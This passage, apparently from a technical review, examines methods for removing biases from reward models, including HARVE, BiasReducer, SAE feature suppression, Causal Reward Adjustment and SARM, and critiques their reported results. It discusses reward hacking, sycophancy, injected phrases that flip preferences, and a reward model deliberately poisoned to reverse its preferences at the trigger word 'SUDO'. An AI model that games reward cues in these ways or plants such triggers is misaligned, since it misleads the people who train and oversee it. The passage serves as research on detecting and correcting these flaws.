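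Part of the increase follows from how the pairs were selected. A fooled pair is one in which w · (h_hacked − h_gold) is positive, so an average over fooled pairs must have a positive cosine with w. Across all pairs, the cosine was negative in 17 of the 31 combinations, so the gold responses already scored higher on average. Projecting out the direction at α = 1 would have erased that average difference, and a higher strength would have made the hacked responses score higher. Filtering prevents this by ensuring that the edit moves scores in the right direction on the examples that define it.

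The filter also leaves little data. Each direction comes from nine pairs on average, and four of the 31 come from only three. With so few examples in a space of thousands of dimensions, a direction can easily pick up details of the particular questions. The paper measures the filter's effect only through the cosine. It doesn't report the accuracy of an edit built from all pairs, so the filter's practical benefit is unknown.

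### HARVE's gains

Liu and colleagues report that the edit raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by an average of 21.1 percentage points. Every reward model improved, with gains ranging from 15.2 points for InternLM2-20B to 36.4 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. These individual gains average 24.0 points, so the 21.1 figure may come from a different set of runs or another way of averaging. Accuracy on the remaining kinds of flaw changed much less, rising in five reward models and falling slightly in three.

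The effect sometimes carried over to flaws that were not used in the edit. All the directions come from legal answers, yet accuracy on LLMBar pairs with an off-topic response rose from 52.2% to 69.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model and from 47.4% to 65.5% for RM-Mistral-7B. For InternLM2-20B, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 63.7%.

On RM-Bench's Hard setting, where the correct answer has the plainer style, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.4 points in their introduction, but the eight models' individual gains average 5.3. Almost half of the total gain comes from RM-Mistral-7B, which improved from 44.4% to 65.1%. These gains are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because Liu and colleagues chose the strength of each model's edit by balancing accuracy on the targeted flaws against accuracy on RM-Bench.

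### Style and the rest of the direction

HARVE's directions might mostly represent polished writing. To test this, Liu and colleagues took gold responses outside the targeted categories and computed a "style direction", the average hidden state of the longest quarter minus that of the shortest quarter. The hacking directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with it. They then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder at right angles to it, and removed either the style direction, the remainders or the full hacking directions.

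| What the edit removed | Change on targeted flaws | Change on other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Style direction only | −0.8 points | +0.1 points |
| Non-style remainder only | +5.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Full hacking directions | +16.7 points | +2.1 points |

Removing the full directions produced a much larger gain than the two separate gains combined. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking comes from interactions among several directions rather than from separate biases.

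The algebra suggests a simpler explanation, in which a large joint gain in accuracy arises without any interaction between the directions. With a linear head, removing both parts at a given strength reduces the average score gap on the pairs that define the directions by exactly the sum of the two separate reductions. But accuracy changes only when a gap changes sign. Suppose a hacked response leads the gold response by 1.0, of which 0.4 comes from style and 0.6 from the remainder. At a strength of 1.25, removing the style part leaves a lead of 0.5 and removing the remainder leaves a lead of 0.25, so neither edit alone changes the ranking. Removing both puts the gold response ahead by 0.25.

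Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Removing the style direction alone raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 8.6 points for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B and lowered it by 15.4 points for InternLM2-1.8B. The style direction in InternLM2-1.8B probably also carries information that helps the model recognise good answers.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the style direction represents more than length, because the difference between paired responses along this direction correlated only weakly (0.20) with their difference in token count. But they had matched the lengths within each pair, and the hacked responses in the targeted categories averaged only about eight tokens longer. With so little variation in length, even a direction that represented length well could show a weak correlation.

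### BiasReducer's named attributes

HARVE needs labelled examples of each failure and then applies the same correction everywhere. Liu and colleagues designed BiasReducer to prepare a set of corrections in advance and select among them without data on which responses people prefer. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity (needless detail or repetition), formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (flattering or deferring to the user).

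The first step is to measure each attribute inside the reward model. BiasReducer trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on the differences in final hidden state between preferred and rejected responses, using 53,678 pairs from a public preference dataset. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, this network reserves one coordinate, z, for each named attribute and trains it with two kinds of signal:

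- **Measurements of existing text.** The length coordinate, for example, should track the difference in word count between the two responses.
- **Controlled rewrites.** The length coordinate should rise when a model expands a response and fall when a model shortens it. Hedging is the one attribute without such rewrites.

An additional coordinate absorbs the changes common to all rewrites, to keep signs of machine rewriting out of the named coordinates. On held-out pairs, the coordinates had an average correlation of 0.55 with the attributes they were meant to track. Fitting the coordinates without the text measurements lowered this correlation to 0.17. Fitting them without the rewrites lowered the share of rewrites that moved the coordinate in the expected direction from 99% to 75%. A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation in an attribute unaccounted for, which limits what the edit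 can guarantee.

### From an attribute to an edit

BiasReducer next finds the direction in the hidden state that varies with the attribute's coordinate, using individual responses from the training data:

C = Cov(h, z) = average of (h − h̄)(z − z̄)

Here h̄ and z̄ are the averages over all responses. Each entry of C corresponds to an entry of h, and is large if that entry of h tends to rise and fall with z. This generalises the difference-of-means probe to attributes that come in degrees. If z is always either 1 (attribute present) or 0 (absent), and a share s of responses have z = 1, then C equals s(1 − s)(μ₊ − μ₋), which points in the same direction as Fein and colleagues' probe.

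The edit subtracts part of the head's component along C:

w(λ) = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

This is the head edit from the start of the section with a single direction, C scaled to unit length, and λ in place of α. To see what it guarantees, note that the reward is linear in h. Its covariance with the attribute coordinate is therefore

Cov(w · h, z) = w · Cov(h, z) = w · C

After the edit, the covariance becomes

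w(λ) · C = w · C − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · (C · C) = (1 − λ)(w · C)

At λ = 1, the edited reward has zero covariance with the learned coordinate z across the training responses. Below 1 some covariance remains, and above 1 it changes sign. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to C · C to avoid division by zero.) Since z tracks the real attribute imperfectly, the edited reward may still vary with actual word count.

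A reward with zero covariance with an attribute can also still depend on that attribute. In the earlier two-entry example, the head was w = (2, 1), with correctness first and length second. Suppose longer responses in the training data also tend to be more correct, so that C = (1, 2). Then w · C = 4 and C · C = 5, and the edited head at λ = 1 is (1.2, −0.6). The reward's covariance with length is now zero, but correctness has lost 40% of its weight, and the head penalises length to offset the indirect association through correctness. A probe built from answers that differed only in length would have been (0, 1), and projecting it out would have given (2, 0).

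The edit's effect depends heavily on the data used to estimate C. When Liu and colleagues estimated C from differences between preferred and rejected responses, the average gain of a single edit on one benchmark fell from 15.7 points to −0.8. These differences also contain whatever made one response better, which may be why removing them hurt. Using the network's decoder directions instead of C gave almost no gain.

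### Choosing the strength within an accuracy budget

For each attribute, Liu and colleagues try 12 strengths between 0.125 and 2. They rule out any that lower preference accuracy by more than two percentage points on 13,172 validation pairs. From the rest, they choose the strength that changes the reward scores most on average.

The change in a response's score is proportional to λ, so this rule always selects the largest λ allowed. If an edit hardly affects accuracy on the validation pairs, the rule selects λ = 2, which fully reverses the covariance, even where λ = 1 would have removed it. Only the accuracy budget prevents overcorrection, and it works only to the extent that the validation pairs resemble the data on which the reward model will be used.

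Choosing a separate strength for each attribute gave average gains of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three test benchmarks. Using λ = 1 throughout gave 7.7, 12.6 and 4.1. λ = 1 did better on the first benchmark because of GRM-8B, which gained 22.8 points at λ = 1 and 9.2 at its selected strength. The stronger edit presumably exceeded the accuracy budget.

### Choosing attributes for a new dataset

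Before scoring a new dataset, BiasReducer selects which of the prepared edits to apply, using only the responses, their hidden states and the original scores. For each attribute, it computes how strongly the reward covaries with the attribute's coordinate on the new data and how much the prepared edit would change the scores. It ranks the attributes on each measure, adds the two ranks, and gives priority to the attribute with the lowest total.

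BiasReducer-S applies only the top-ranked edit, while BiasReducer-M combines up to four. BiasReducer-M adds edits in ranked order, checks after each addition that the combined head stays within the two-point limit on accuracy loss, and weakens or skips the new edit if it doesn't. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the top-ranked edit on RM-Bench-Hard targeted sycophancy, with a strength of 0.875. On Arena-StyleConflict, the top-ranked edit targeted length, with a strength of 1.5, which turns a positive covariance with length into a negative one half as large.

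A strong covariance shows that the reward depends on an attribute, but not that the dependence is a mistake. Without preference labels, the method can't separate a bias toward length from a justified preference for more complete answers. Its selections were still fairly good on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of surface cues such as an authoritative tone or flattery. In 30 of 35 combinations of reward model and cue (86%), the selected edits included the one that would have helped most. Picking four of the seven attributes at random would do so 57% of the time. Using 100 response pairs per cue gave the same top choice as the full set 89% of the time, so the method needs little data.

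Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose an edit separately for each dataset. They compared this with always applying the sycophancy edit and with always applying the edit that had performed best on the validation pairs. The table gives averages over five reward models.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Always sycophancy | Always best validation edit | BiasReducer-S | BiasReducer-M |
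|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | +3.9 | +6.6 | +6.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | +5.0 | +10.1 | +15.7 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | +1.8 | +1.0 | +6.0 | +6.9 |

BiasReducer-M has the highest average gain on each of the three benchmarks, and it improved all five reward models on each. But it can combine four edits, whereas the fixed rules use one. BiasReducer-S is the fairer comparison, and on RM-Bench-Hard it did slightly worse than always applying the best validation edit. Its advantage is clearest on JudgeBiasBench, where it beat that rule for all five reward models. Each of the seven cues there has its own set of pairs, so BiasReducer-S could choose a new edit for each cue. Data in ordinary use would mix the cues, which would probably reduce the benefit of choosing.

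The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict is also hard to interpret, because a rule that always scored the shorter response higher would get every pair right. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark from 1,000 real user votes in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. RM-Bench-Hard similarly rewards a preference for plain answers, and neither HARVE nor BiasReducer reports accuracy on RM-Bench-Easy, which would reveal an overcorrection. BiasReducer's accuracy budget offers some protection, since the edited head must still rank ordinary preference pairs almost as well as before. Even after the edit, average accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict was only 50.8%.

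HARVE and BiasReducer-M were both tested on RM-Mistral-7B, which starts at 16.5% accuracy on the chat questions of RM-Bench-Hard. HARVE raised this to 53.8% and BiasReducer-M to 34.0%. HARVE used only 37 fooled pairs, all about law, but its strength of 2.50 was chosen with knowledge of RM-Bench results, while BiasReducer used no preference labels from the benchmark.

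## Can sparse autoencoder features be switched off to remove a bias?

In the edits described so far, researchers choose a property, such as length or hedging, and then look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without labels, so researchers can instead start by searching those features for ones that raise or lower the reward for no good reason. In principle, this could reveal a bias that nobody had thought to test for.

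Researchers train an SAE on the activations of one or more layers, or reuse an existing one. They rank its features by their effect on the reward and read the texts that activate the top features to guess what each represents. They switch off or rescale any that look spurious and check whether the rewards change as intended. They also need to know how much of that change comes from the SAE's reconstruction error.

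### Finding the features that move the reward

An early attempt used an open reward model of about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences between helpful and harmless replies. The researchers trained SAEs on six of its layers, each with about 32,000 features. Switching off every feature in turn to see how the reward changed would have taken too many runs. They used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

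change in reward from switching off feature j ≈ −fⱼ · (∂r/∂fⱼ)

Here fⱼ is how active the feature is, and the derivative is how fast the reward r changes with it. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all features. The estimate is exact if the reward is linear in the feature, but it can be far off if later layers respond nonlinearly. The researchers therefore used it only to shortlist 300 features, which they switched off one at a time.

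One of these features was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Several others lowered the reward for web addresses, and switching off the five most influential features still left part of this penalty. Four were active on an exchange of thanks. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the answer "France's capital is Paris" raised its reward a lot, and switching off the four features removed only part of the gain. With the wording "The capital of France is Paris", switching them off removed the whole gain. These biases probably involved more features than the search had found.

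A simpler way to find such biases is to read the highest-scoring responses, guess what they have in common, and add that trait to an ordinary answer to see if the reward rises. This works well for obvious cues like length. An SAE can help check whether the rewrite changed anything else. For example, someone who shortens an answer may also remove its final full stop, and the list of active features would show both changes.

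### Switching a feature off without losing the rest

With the reconstruction error written as e, and leaving out a constant term, the activation is

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

There are two ways to switch off feature k. One is to rebuild the activation from the remaining features, which also discards the error:

h′ = h − fₖdₖ − e

The other is to subtract only the feature's own contribution and keep everything else:

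h′ = h − fₖdₖ

If the edit is at the final hidden state, discarding the reconstruction error e changes each response's reward by −w · e, where w is the reward head. This change varies between responses, so it can alter their ranking. Suppose a good answer scores 0.5 higher than a bad one, and the error contributes +0.4 to the good answer's score and −0.2 to the bad one's. Rebuilding both activations without the error puts the good answer 0.1 behind, even with every feature left on.

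We can also rescale a feature by multiplying fₖ by a factor η. The feature is unchanged at η = 1, off at 0, and reversed below 0, so 1 − η corresponds to the edit strength. Unlike a projection, rescaling has no effect on responses where the feature is inactive. But an SAE normally has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so the directions of different features overlap. After we switch one feature off, others may still contribute to the activation along its direction.

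### Suppressing features that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a project at ETH Zürich, tests feature suppression on small changes to a text that reverse a reward model's preference. The researchers started with response pairs that the reward model ranked correctly and changed them in one of three ways:

- **Paraphrase.** GPT-4o reworded the five tokens in each response that most affected the reward, for up to 15 rounds, until the ranking flipped.
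- **Injected phrases.** They added a warning to the better response ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and an endorsement to the worse one.
- **Backdoor.** They added the word "SUDO" to the prompt. This affects only one of the four reward models, which its developers had deliberately trained on poisoned data to reverse its preferences at that word.

On Anthropic HH, the injected phrases flipped 36.0% of the correctly ranked pairs for Skywork-Llama-8B and 76.0% for Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety. A reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it contains a warning, so these pairs do not test a spurious cue alone.

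The SAEs had 16,384 features and used activations from layer 12. For each kind of change, the researchers picked the 200 features whose average activation rose most and multiplied them by −0.001, which is practically the same as switching them off. They call this feature steering. They compared it with *residual correction*, which leaves the reward model's activations alone and adds a learned correction to its score:

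corrected reward = r + u · LayerNorm(f) + b

Here f is the list of feature activations averaged over the response's tokens, LayerNorm rescales that list to a standard range, and u and b are learned. Training pushes the better response's score at least one point above the other's in the changed pairs and penalises any correction to the original pairs.

The table shows results on Anthropic HH. The unedited reward model ranked every test pair correctly before the change to the text and incorrectly after it, so it would score 100% in the two "original pairs" columns and 0% in the two "flipped pairs" columns.

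| Reward model and change | Flipped pairs corrected, steering | Flipped pairs corrected, residual | Original pairs still right, steering | Original pairs still right, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B, paraphrase | 29.5% | 20.5% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, phrases | 25.2% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 96.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B, paraphrase | 44.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B, phrases | 60.5% | 95.2% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
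| Beaver-7B, paraphrase | 25.5% | 65.3% | 92.3% | 85.2% |
| Beaver-7B, phrases | 39.3% | 100.0% | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Poisoned-7B, paraphrase | 35.4% | 26.6% | 84.8% | 98.1% |
| Poisoned-7B, phrases | 50.4% | 92.0% | 82.5% | 95.6% |
| Poisoned-7B, backdoor | 95.1% | 21.3% | 95.6% | 97.7% |

Feature steering corrected nearly all the backdoor pairs but usually less than half of the others. The researchers repeated the experiment on Poisoned-7B with 200 random features to test whether the choice of features mattered. The random features corrected 14.1% of the backdoor pairs and 27.0% of the phrase pairs, so the selected features clearly did better on both. On the paraphrase pairs the results were almost the same, with random features correcting 34.8% and selected features 35.4%.

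The paraphrase result probably reflects how the researchers made the pairs. They stopped rewording as soon as the ranking flipped, so the two scores are often very close, and almost any disturbance will restore the correct ranking in some pairs. The backdoor, by contrast, is a single planted word that activates a concentrated set of features. Ordinary biases such as length or a confident tone have no single trigger word, so success against the backdoor is weak evidence that the method would work on them.

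Residual correction did much better on injected phrases, and it avoids reconstruction error because it leaves the original score intact. But it is closer to training a small second reward head than to switching off a feature. The same correction trained on ordinary hidden states fixed 74.9% of the phrase pairs for Poisoned-7B, compared with 92.0% using SAE features. On phrases it had not been trained on, such as "[Reviewer note] Verified as accurate", residual correction fixed 68.7% of the pairs for Skywork-Llama-8B, down from 81.3%. When the researchers mixed all three kinds of change for Poisoned-7B, it fixed only 17.1%, while steering fixed 78.0%, probably because most of the mixed pairs were backdoor pairs.

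### How much damage comes from the reconstruction

The steering formula in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* starts from the rebuilt activation and doesn't add the error back. This may explain its effect on RewardBench 2, the general accuracy test. For Skywork-Qwen-4B, the overall score fell from 83.0 to between 57.9 and 59.8 in all four steering experiments. The fall was about the same whether the features came from paraphrases or injected phrases, and whether the pairs came from Anthropic HH or from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. This suggests a common cause rather than the loss of particular features. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the score fell from 87.0 to about 81. (These overall scores seem to weight each domain by its number of prompts. As a plain average of the six domains, the drop for Skywork-Qwen-4B with the HH paraphrase features is from 77.9 to 50.5.)

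The pattern across domains also suggests that poor reconstruction caused the loss of accuracy. The researchers trained the SAEs only on Anthropic HH, about 16 million tokens of dialogue, much of it about harmful requests. With the HH paraphrase features switched off, Skywork-Qwen-4B's accuracy on safety prompts rose from 92.0% to 93.1%. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 37.2% on mathematics and from 96.4% to 59.4% on focus (staying on topic), and its score on questions with several right answers fell from 84.3 to 30.4. An SAE trained on little mathematics may reconstruct mathematical activations badly. A run that reconstructed the activations with every feature left on would test this directly, but the paper doesn't include one.

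The random-feature control gives some further support. On Poisoned-7B, steering with random features left 86.7%, 83.2% and 95.8% of the original pairs correct for the three kinds of change, almost the same as with the selected features. Most of the damage to ordinary rankings therefore did not depend on which features were suppressed. Either the reconstruction caused it, or suppressing any 200 features would have caused it. Adding e back after the edit would take almost no extra work and would rule out one of these explanations.

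In the experiments, detecting a change was also much easier than correcting for it. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a classifier using SAE features could tell paraphrased pairs from original ones 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% using ordinary hidden states. Yet steering corrected only 29.5% of the same kind of pairs. A feature that reliably marks a change in the text is therefore not necessarily what changes the score. The SAE classifier's advantage over the hidden-state classifier may come partly from the order of operations. The SAE applies a threshold at every token before the activations are averaged, so a brief, strong signal survives. Ordinary hidden states are averaged without a threshold, which can obscure the signal.

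### Averaging over a feature's possible values

Setting a feature to zero can push the model into an unusual state if that feature is normally active. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the feature's value with each of a range of typical values and averages the resulting scores. It applies this method to process reward models, which score every step of a worked solution rather than only the finished response. A search procedure uses these scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. In one example, the reward model gives a score of 0.973 to a step that requires x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

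They trained an SAE on each layer, using 18,000 solutions to mathematics problems containing over 190,000 steps in total. They labelled a step as reward hacking if it was mathematically wrong but had a high score, and every other step as normal. For each feature they computed a t-statistic, the difference between the feature's average activations in the two groups relative to the uncertainty in that difference. They selected features with a t-statistic above 4 or below −4.

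To adjust the score of a step, the method divides the activation values of a selected feature across the dataset into bins. It sets the feature to the midpoint z of each bin in turn, rebuilds the activation, and runs the rest of the reward model. The adjusted score is the average, weighted by how often each value occurs:

adjusted reward = Σ P(z) · r(step, with the feature set to z)

The feature's actual value in the step no longer appears in this formula, so it can't affect the score. The same is true if we set the feature to zero. Suppose the score is a + c·f, where f is the feature's activation and a depends on everything else. Switching the feature off gives a, while averaging gives a + c·f̄, where f̄ is the feature's average value over the dataset. The extra term is the same for every step, so it doesn't change the ranking. Averaging takes more compute and produces a different ranking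 only if the later layers respond nonlinearly to the feature.

Song and colleagues justify the average with a causal argument. Style affects both how a step is written and the score that annotators gave it, which creates an association between the two that is unrelated to correctness. Averaging over all values of the style, whatever the step's own style is, removes this association. But a step's style is part of its text, so no dataset can contain the same step with a different style. The edited activation has to substitute for the missing example, which works only if the feature represents only style.

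The selection method doesn't guarantee that the chosen features respond only to the bias. The normal group contains correct steps as well as low-scoring wrong steps, so a feature that responds to mistakes would also differ between the groups. Averaging over its values would make the reward model less able to detect mistakes. Such features don't seem to have dominated, since editing the selected features lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed those of normal steps. Editing random features had almost no effect on either.

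The adjusted scores also improved solution accuracy on both datasets in all six combinations that Song and colleagues tested, which paired two process reward models with three policies. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. Individual gains ranged from 0.3 to 3.6 points, and the smallest could be noise. Like the steering experiments, this method rebuilds activations without adding the reconstruction error back, but it apparently does much less damage. This is probably because Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on solutions to the same kinds of problems they used for testing.

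### Building the reward out of features

The reconstruction error matters only because the edited features have to be turned back into an activation. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this by computing the reward directly from the features. They call the result SARM. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a language model, discard all later layers, and attach a new linear head to the SAE's features:

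r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_M f_M

The SAE learns from the activation at the last token of each sentence, on the assumption that this token summarises more of the meaning than the others do. Zhang and colleagues then freeze the SAE and train the lower layers and the new head on about 80,000 preference pairs. The version based on Llama-3 8B has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any response.

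Each feature now has one weight, and changing that weight from wₖ to wₖ′ changes a response's reward by exactly (wₖ′ − wₖ)fₖ. Setting the weight to zero switches the feature off without affecting responses where the feature is inactive. However, SARM is a new kind of reward model that must be trained, so this method can't repair an existing one.

To test control over the feature weights, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. The test strengthened a useful feature rather than removing a spurious one. The other scores also combine rejected responses to safety prompts with responses to every other kind of prompt, so a rise among the rejected safety responses could have been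 hard to see. If those scores rose as much as the preferred ones, the reward model became no better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report ranking accuracy after the change.

Using features in the head did not make SARM less accurate than ordinary reward models. The 8B-based version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, an earlier and weaker member of the Skywork family, scored 71.8. Replacing the SAE with randomly initialised weights of the same size before training the reward model lowered SARM's score to 68.4. Training the SAE on all tokens instead of only the last one in each sentence gave a score of 71.5.

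SAFER (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a related method from several of the same researchers, uses SAE features without directly changing any activation or weight. It identifies safety-related features in a reward model and uses them to select which preference pairs to clean up or, in a test of vulnerability, to corrupt. Any correction comes from training on the changed data. This also avoids reconstruction error, but it loses the main advantage of editing, that the reward model needs no further training.

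### Why a feature's own direction can make a weak edit

SAE features can also supply directions for editing the reward head, so they can be compared with other directions under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues made this comparison using BiasReducer's network, in which each attribute's coordinate has a decoder direction, equivalent to d in an ordinary SAE. They edited the head along either this direction or the covariance direction C.

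| Benchmark | Decoder direction | Covariance direction |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | +0.5 points | +6.2 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | +0.4 points | +15.7 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | +0.6 points | +6.0 points |

To see how the two can differ so much, write the hidden state as a sum of features and ignore the reconstruction error. Its covariance with feature 1 is then

C = Cov(h, f₁) = Var(f₁)d₁ + Cov(f₂, f₁)d₂ + Cov(f₃, f₁)d₃ + …

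The covariance direction includes the feature's own direction and also the directions of all the features that tend to occur with it. Suppose feature 1 represents length and feature 2 represents bulleted lists, with d₁ and d₂ at right angles. The head gives them weights of 0.2 and 1. If the variance of f₁ is 1 and its covariance with f₂ is 0.5, the reward's covariance with length is

0.2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7

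Removing d₁ from the head eliminates only the first term, so 0.5 of the 0.7 covariance remains. Longer answers still score higher because they contain more lists. Removing the component along C = d₁ + 0.5d₂ brings the covariance to zero and leaves the head with weights of −0.36 and 0.72. Correlated features may also explain why switching off the "Thank you" features removed only part of the gain, since other features that respond to the same exchange could still have affected the score.

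However, the covariance edit is better only if the related features are also spurious. Otherwise it takes weight away from useful features, as it did from correctness in the earlier two-entry example. The narrow edit is less likely to harm useful features, but it is also less effective against a bias spread over many features.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates need supervision. They trained a plain SAE on the same preference pairs and matched each attribute to the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly. On new pairs, these coordinates had an average correlation of 0.26 with the attributes, compared with 0.55 for the supervised ones. Editing with the plain SAE still gave average gains of 5.0, 7.4 and 1.1 points on the three benchmarks, but these were smaller than the gains from BiasReducer-S and BiasReducer-M, which use supervised coordinates. Plain SAE features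 can therefore help reduce bias, but a single feature rarely corresponds to exactly the attribute a developer wants to remove.

Sparsity makes SAE features readable, but it may also make editing less effective. BiasReducer normally lets half of its coordinates be active at once, whereas SARM allows about 0.3%. When Liu and colleagues allowed only a quarter, the average gains of BiasReducer-M fell from 8.3 to 5.6 points, from 18.0 to 7.4, and from 6.9 to 1.7. Every response has an attribute like length to some degree, so a coordinate that is often forced to zero measures it less well.

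### Features with misleading names

Even if a feature affects the reward, researchers need to know what it represents before they can decide whether to switch it off. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read texts that activate SARM's features and name each feature. It named one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations". The examples listed for that feature include a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but also the stock closing "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If this feature raises the reward of answers that end with a polite offer of help, it contains the kind of cue that a developer would want to remove, but a developer who saw only the name would be unlikely to look for that cue there.

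Other feature names are similarly imprecise. One sentence about code reusability appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". A feature named "derogatory and offensive" is also active on advice to live frugally and use aliases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE is not guaranteed to find concepts that match human ones.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took solutions that a policy had written during GRPO training and sorted them by reward into 1,000 "good" and 1,000 "bad" examples. They ran these through Llama-3.1-8B and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its activations. Some features separated the two groups clearly. On a scale from 0 (the groups overlap) to 1 (they are completely apart), the selected features scored 0.79,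 while all the features together scored 0.005. This separation alone doesn't show that the selected features represent good reasoning.

Nagilla and colleagues then tested how well simpler information could separate good solutions from bad ones. A classifier using only word and phrase counts reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out examples, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier using only three facts about a solution's form (its length, whether the reasoning section ended properly, and whether the final answer was in a box) reached 0.70, though this figure varied a lot between subsets of the data. The final answer was boxed in 99% of good solutions and 69% of bad ones, and the median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. The sparse autoencoder features seem to have captured mostly whether the solution was complete.

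The high separation score also depended on fitting the SAE and choosing the features on the same 2,000 examples used to measure it. A general SAE for the same language model, trained on ordinary text, scored 0.012 with all its features and only 0.02 with the 50 that differed most between the groups. Nagilla and colleagues did not train an SAE on unfiltered solutions of the same kind, so they can't tell whether the difference came from sorting the solutions by reward or just from training on mathematical solutions. They also studied an ordinary language model and did not switch off any features, so their result is a reason to be cautious about feature names but doesn't show what effect an edit would have.

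The same problem could affect the t-test that Song and colleagues used to find reward-hacking features, because wrong steps with high scores may also differ from other steps in length, position or notation. A stricter method would compare steps matched on these properties, then confirm the chosen features on solutions not used to select them. Even when a feature is correctly named, it may not be clear whether to switch it off. For example, a boxed answer is a spurious sign of quality when the answer is wrong, but a solution that stops before reaching any answer really is worse.

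## Why do some biases resist removal?

A single direction in activation space can carry both a bias and information the reward model needs. Partly for this reason, Fein and colleagues divide biases into two groups. They call length, hedging and answer position "low-complexity" biases, because projecting out one or a few directions reduces them. They call agreement with the user and a preference for particular models' writing styles "high-complexity" biases, which they think a linear edit cannot isolate. However, position bias hardly changed in several of the newer reward models, so the boundary between the groups is less sharp than these labels imply.

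### A probe that measures two things

Take the reward head w = (2, 1) again, with correctness first and length second. Suppose the long examples used to build the length probe are also somewhat more correct than the short ones, perhaps because the model that lengthened them fixed a few errors. The probe then tilts toward correctness and might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Its dot product with the head is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so full projection gives

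(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The weight on correctness falls by 60% and the preference for length reverses. A long correct answer (correctness 1, length 4) used to score 6, against 1 for a short wrong answer (correctness 0, length 1). It now scores −1.6, against −0.6 for the wrong answer. The guarantee still holds, because the long and short examples used to fit the probe now have the same average score. But the long examples were more correct, so they should have kept part of their lead.

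A weaker edit does better here. At a strength of 0.5, the head becomes (1.4, 0.2), which keeps 70% of its original weight on correctness and 20% of its original weight on length. A strength of 0.625 would bring the length weight to zero, but finding that value requires knowing how far the probe is tilted. In the extreme case, where the probe points in the same direction as the reward head, any edit below full strength shrinks all the scores in proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged, while a full-strength edit gives every response the same score.

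### Agreement with the user

Cleaner examples can reduce how much a length probe also tracks correctness, because a writer can lengthen an answer without changing whether it is correct. Agreement is harder to separate from correctness because, when a user proposes an answer, agreeing is correct exactly when the user is right.

Fein and colleagues tested for agreement with the user on the same four multiple-choice datasets they used to test hedging. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is Paris" to the user's message, naming either the correct answer or a wrong one. They kept only the questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, because deferring to the user on the others could be reasonable.

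When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 23.7% (Skywork-Qwen-8B), 30.8% (Skywork-Llama-8B), 43.1% (Skywork-Qwen-0.6B), 58.3% (AllenAI-Llama-8B) and 63.3% (DeBERTa) of the retained questions, where the suggestion should have had no effect. When the user suggested the correct answer, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked it first in only 89.3% of cases and DeBERTa in 60.2%, although both had ranked it first without the suggestion. A simple bonus for agreement cannot explain the errors after correct suggestions, because it would only have helped the correct answer, so the extra sentence seems to disturb the ranking in other ways too.

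Fein and colleagues built a probe by contrasting responses that gave the user's suggested answer with responses that gave a different one. They then projected out the probe's direction and measured how often the reward model switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one (harmful agreement) and from a wrong answer to the user's correct one (helpful agreement). The table gives plain averages over the four datasets.

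| Reward model | Harmful agreement, before → after | Helpful agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

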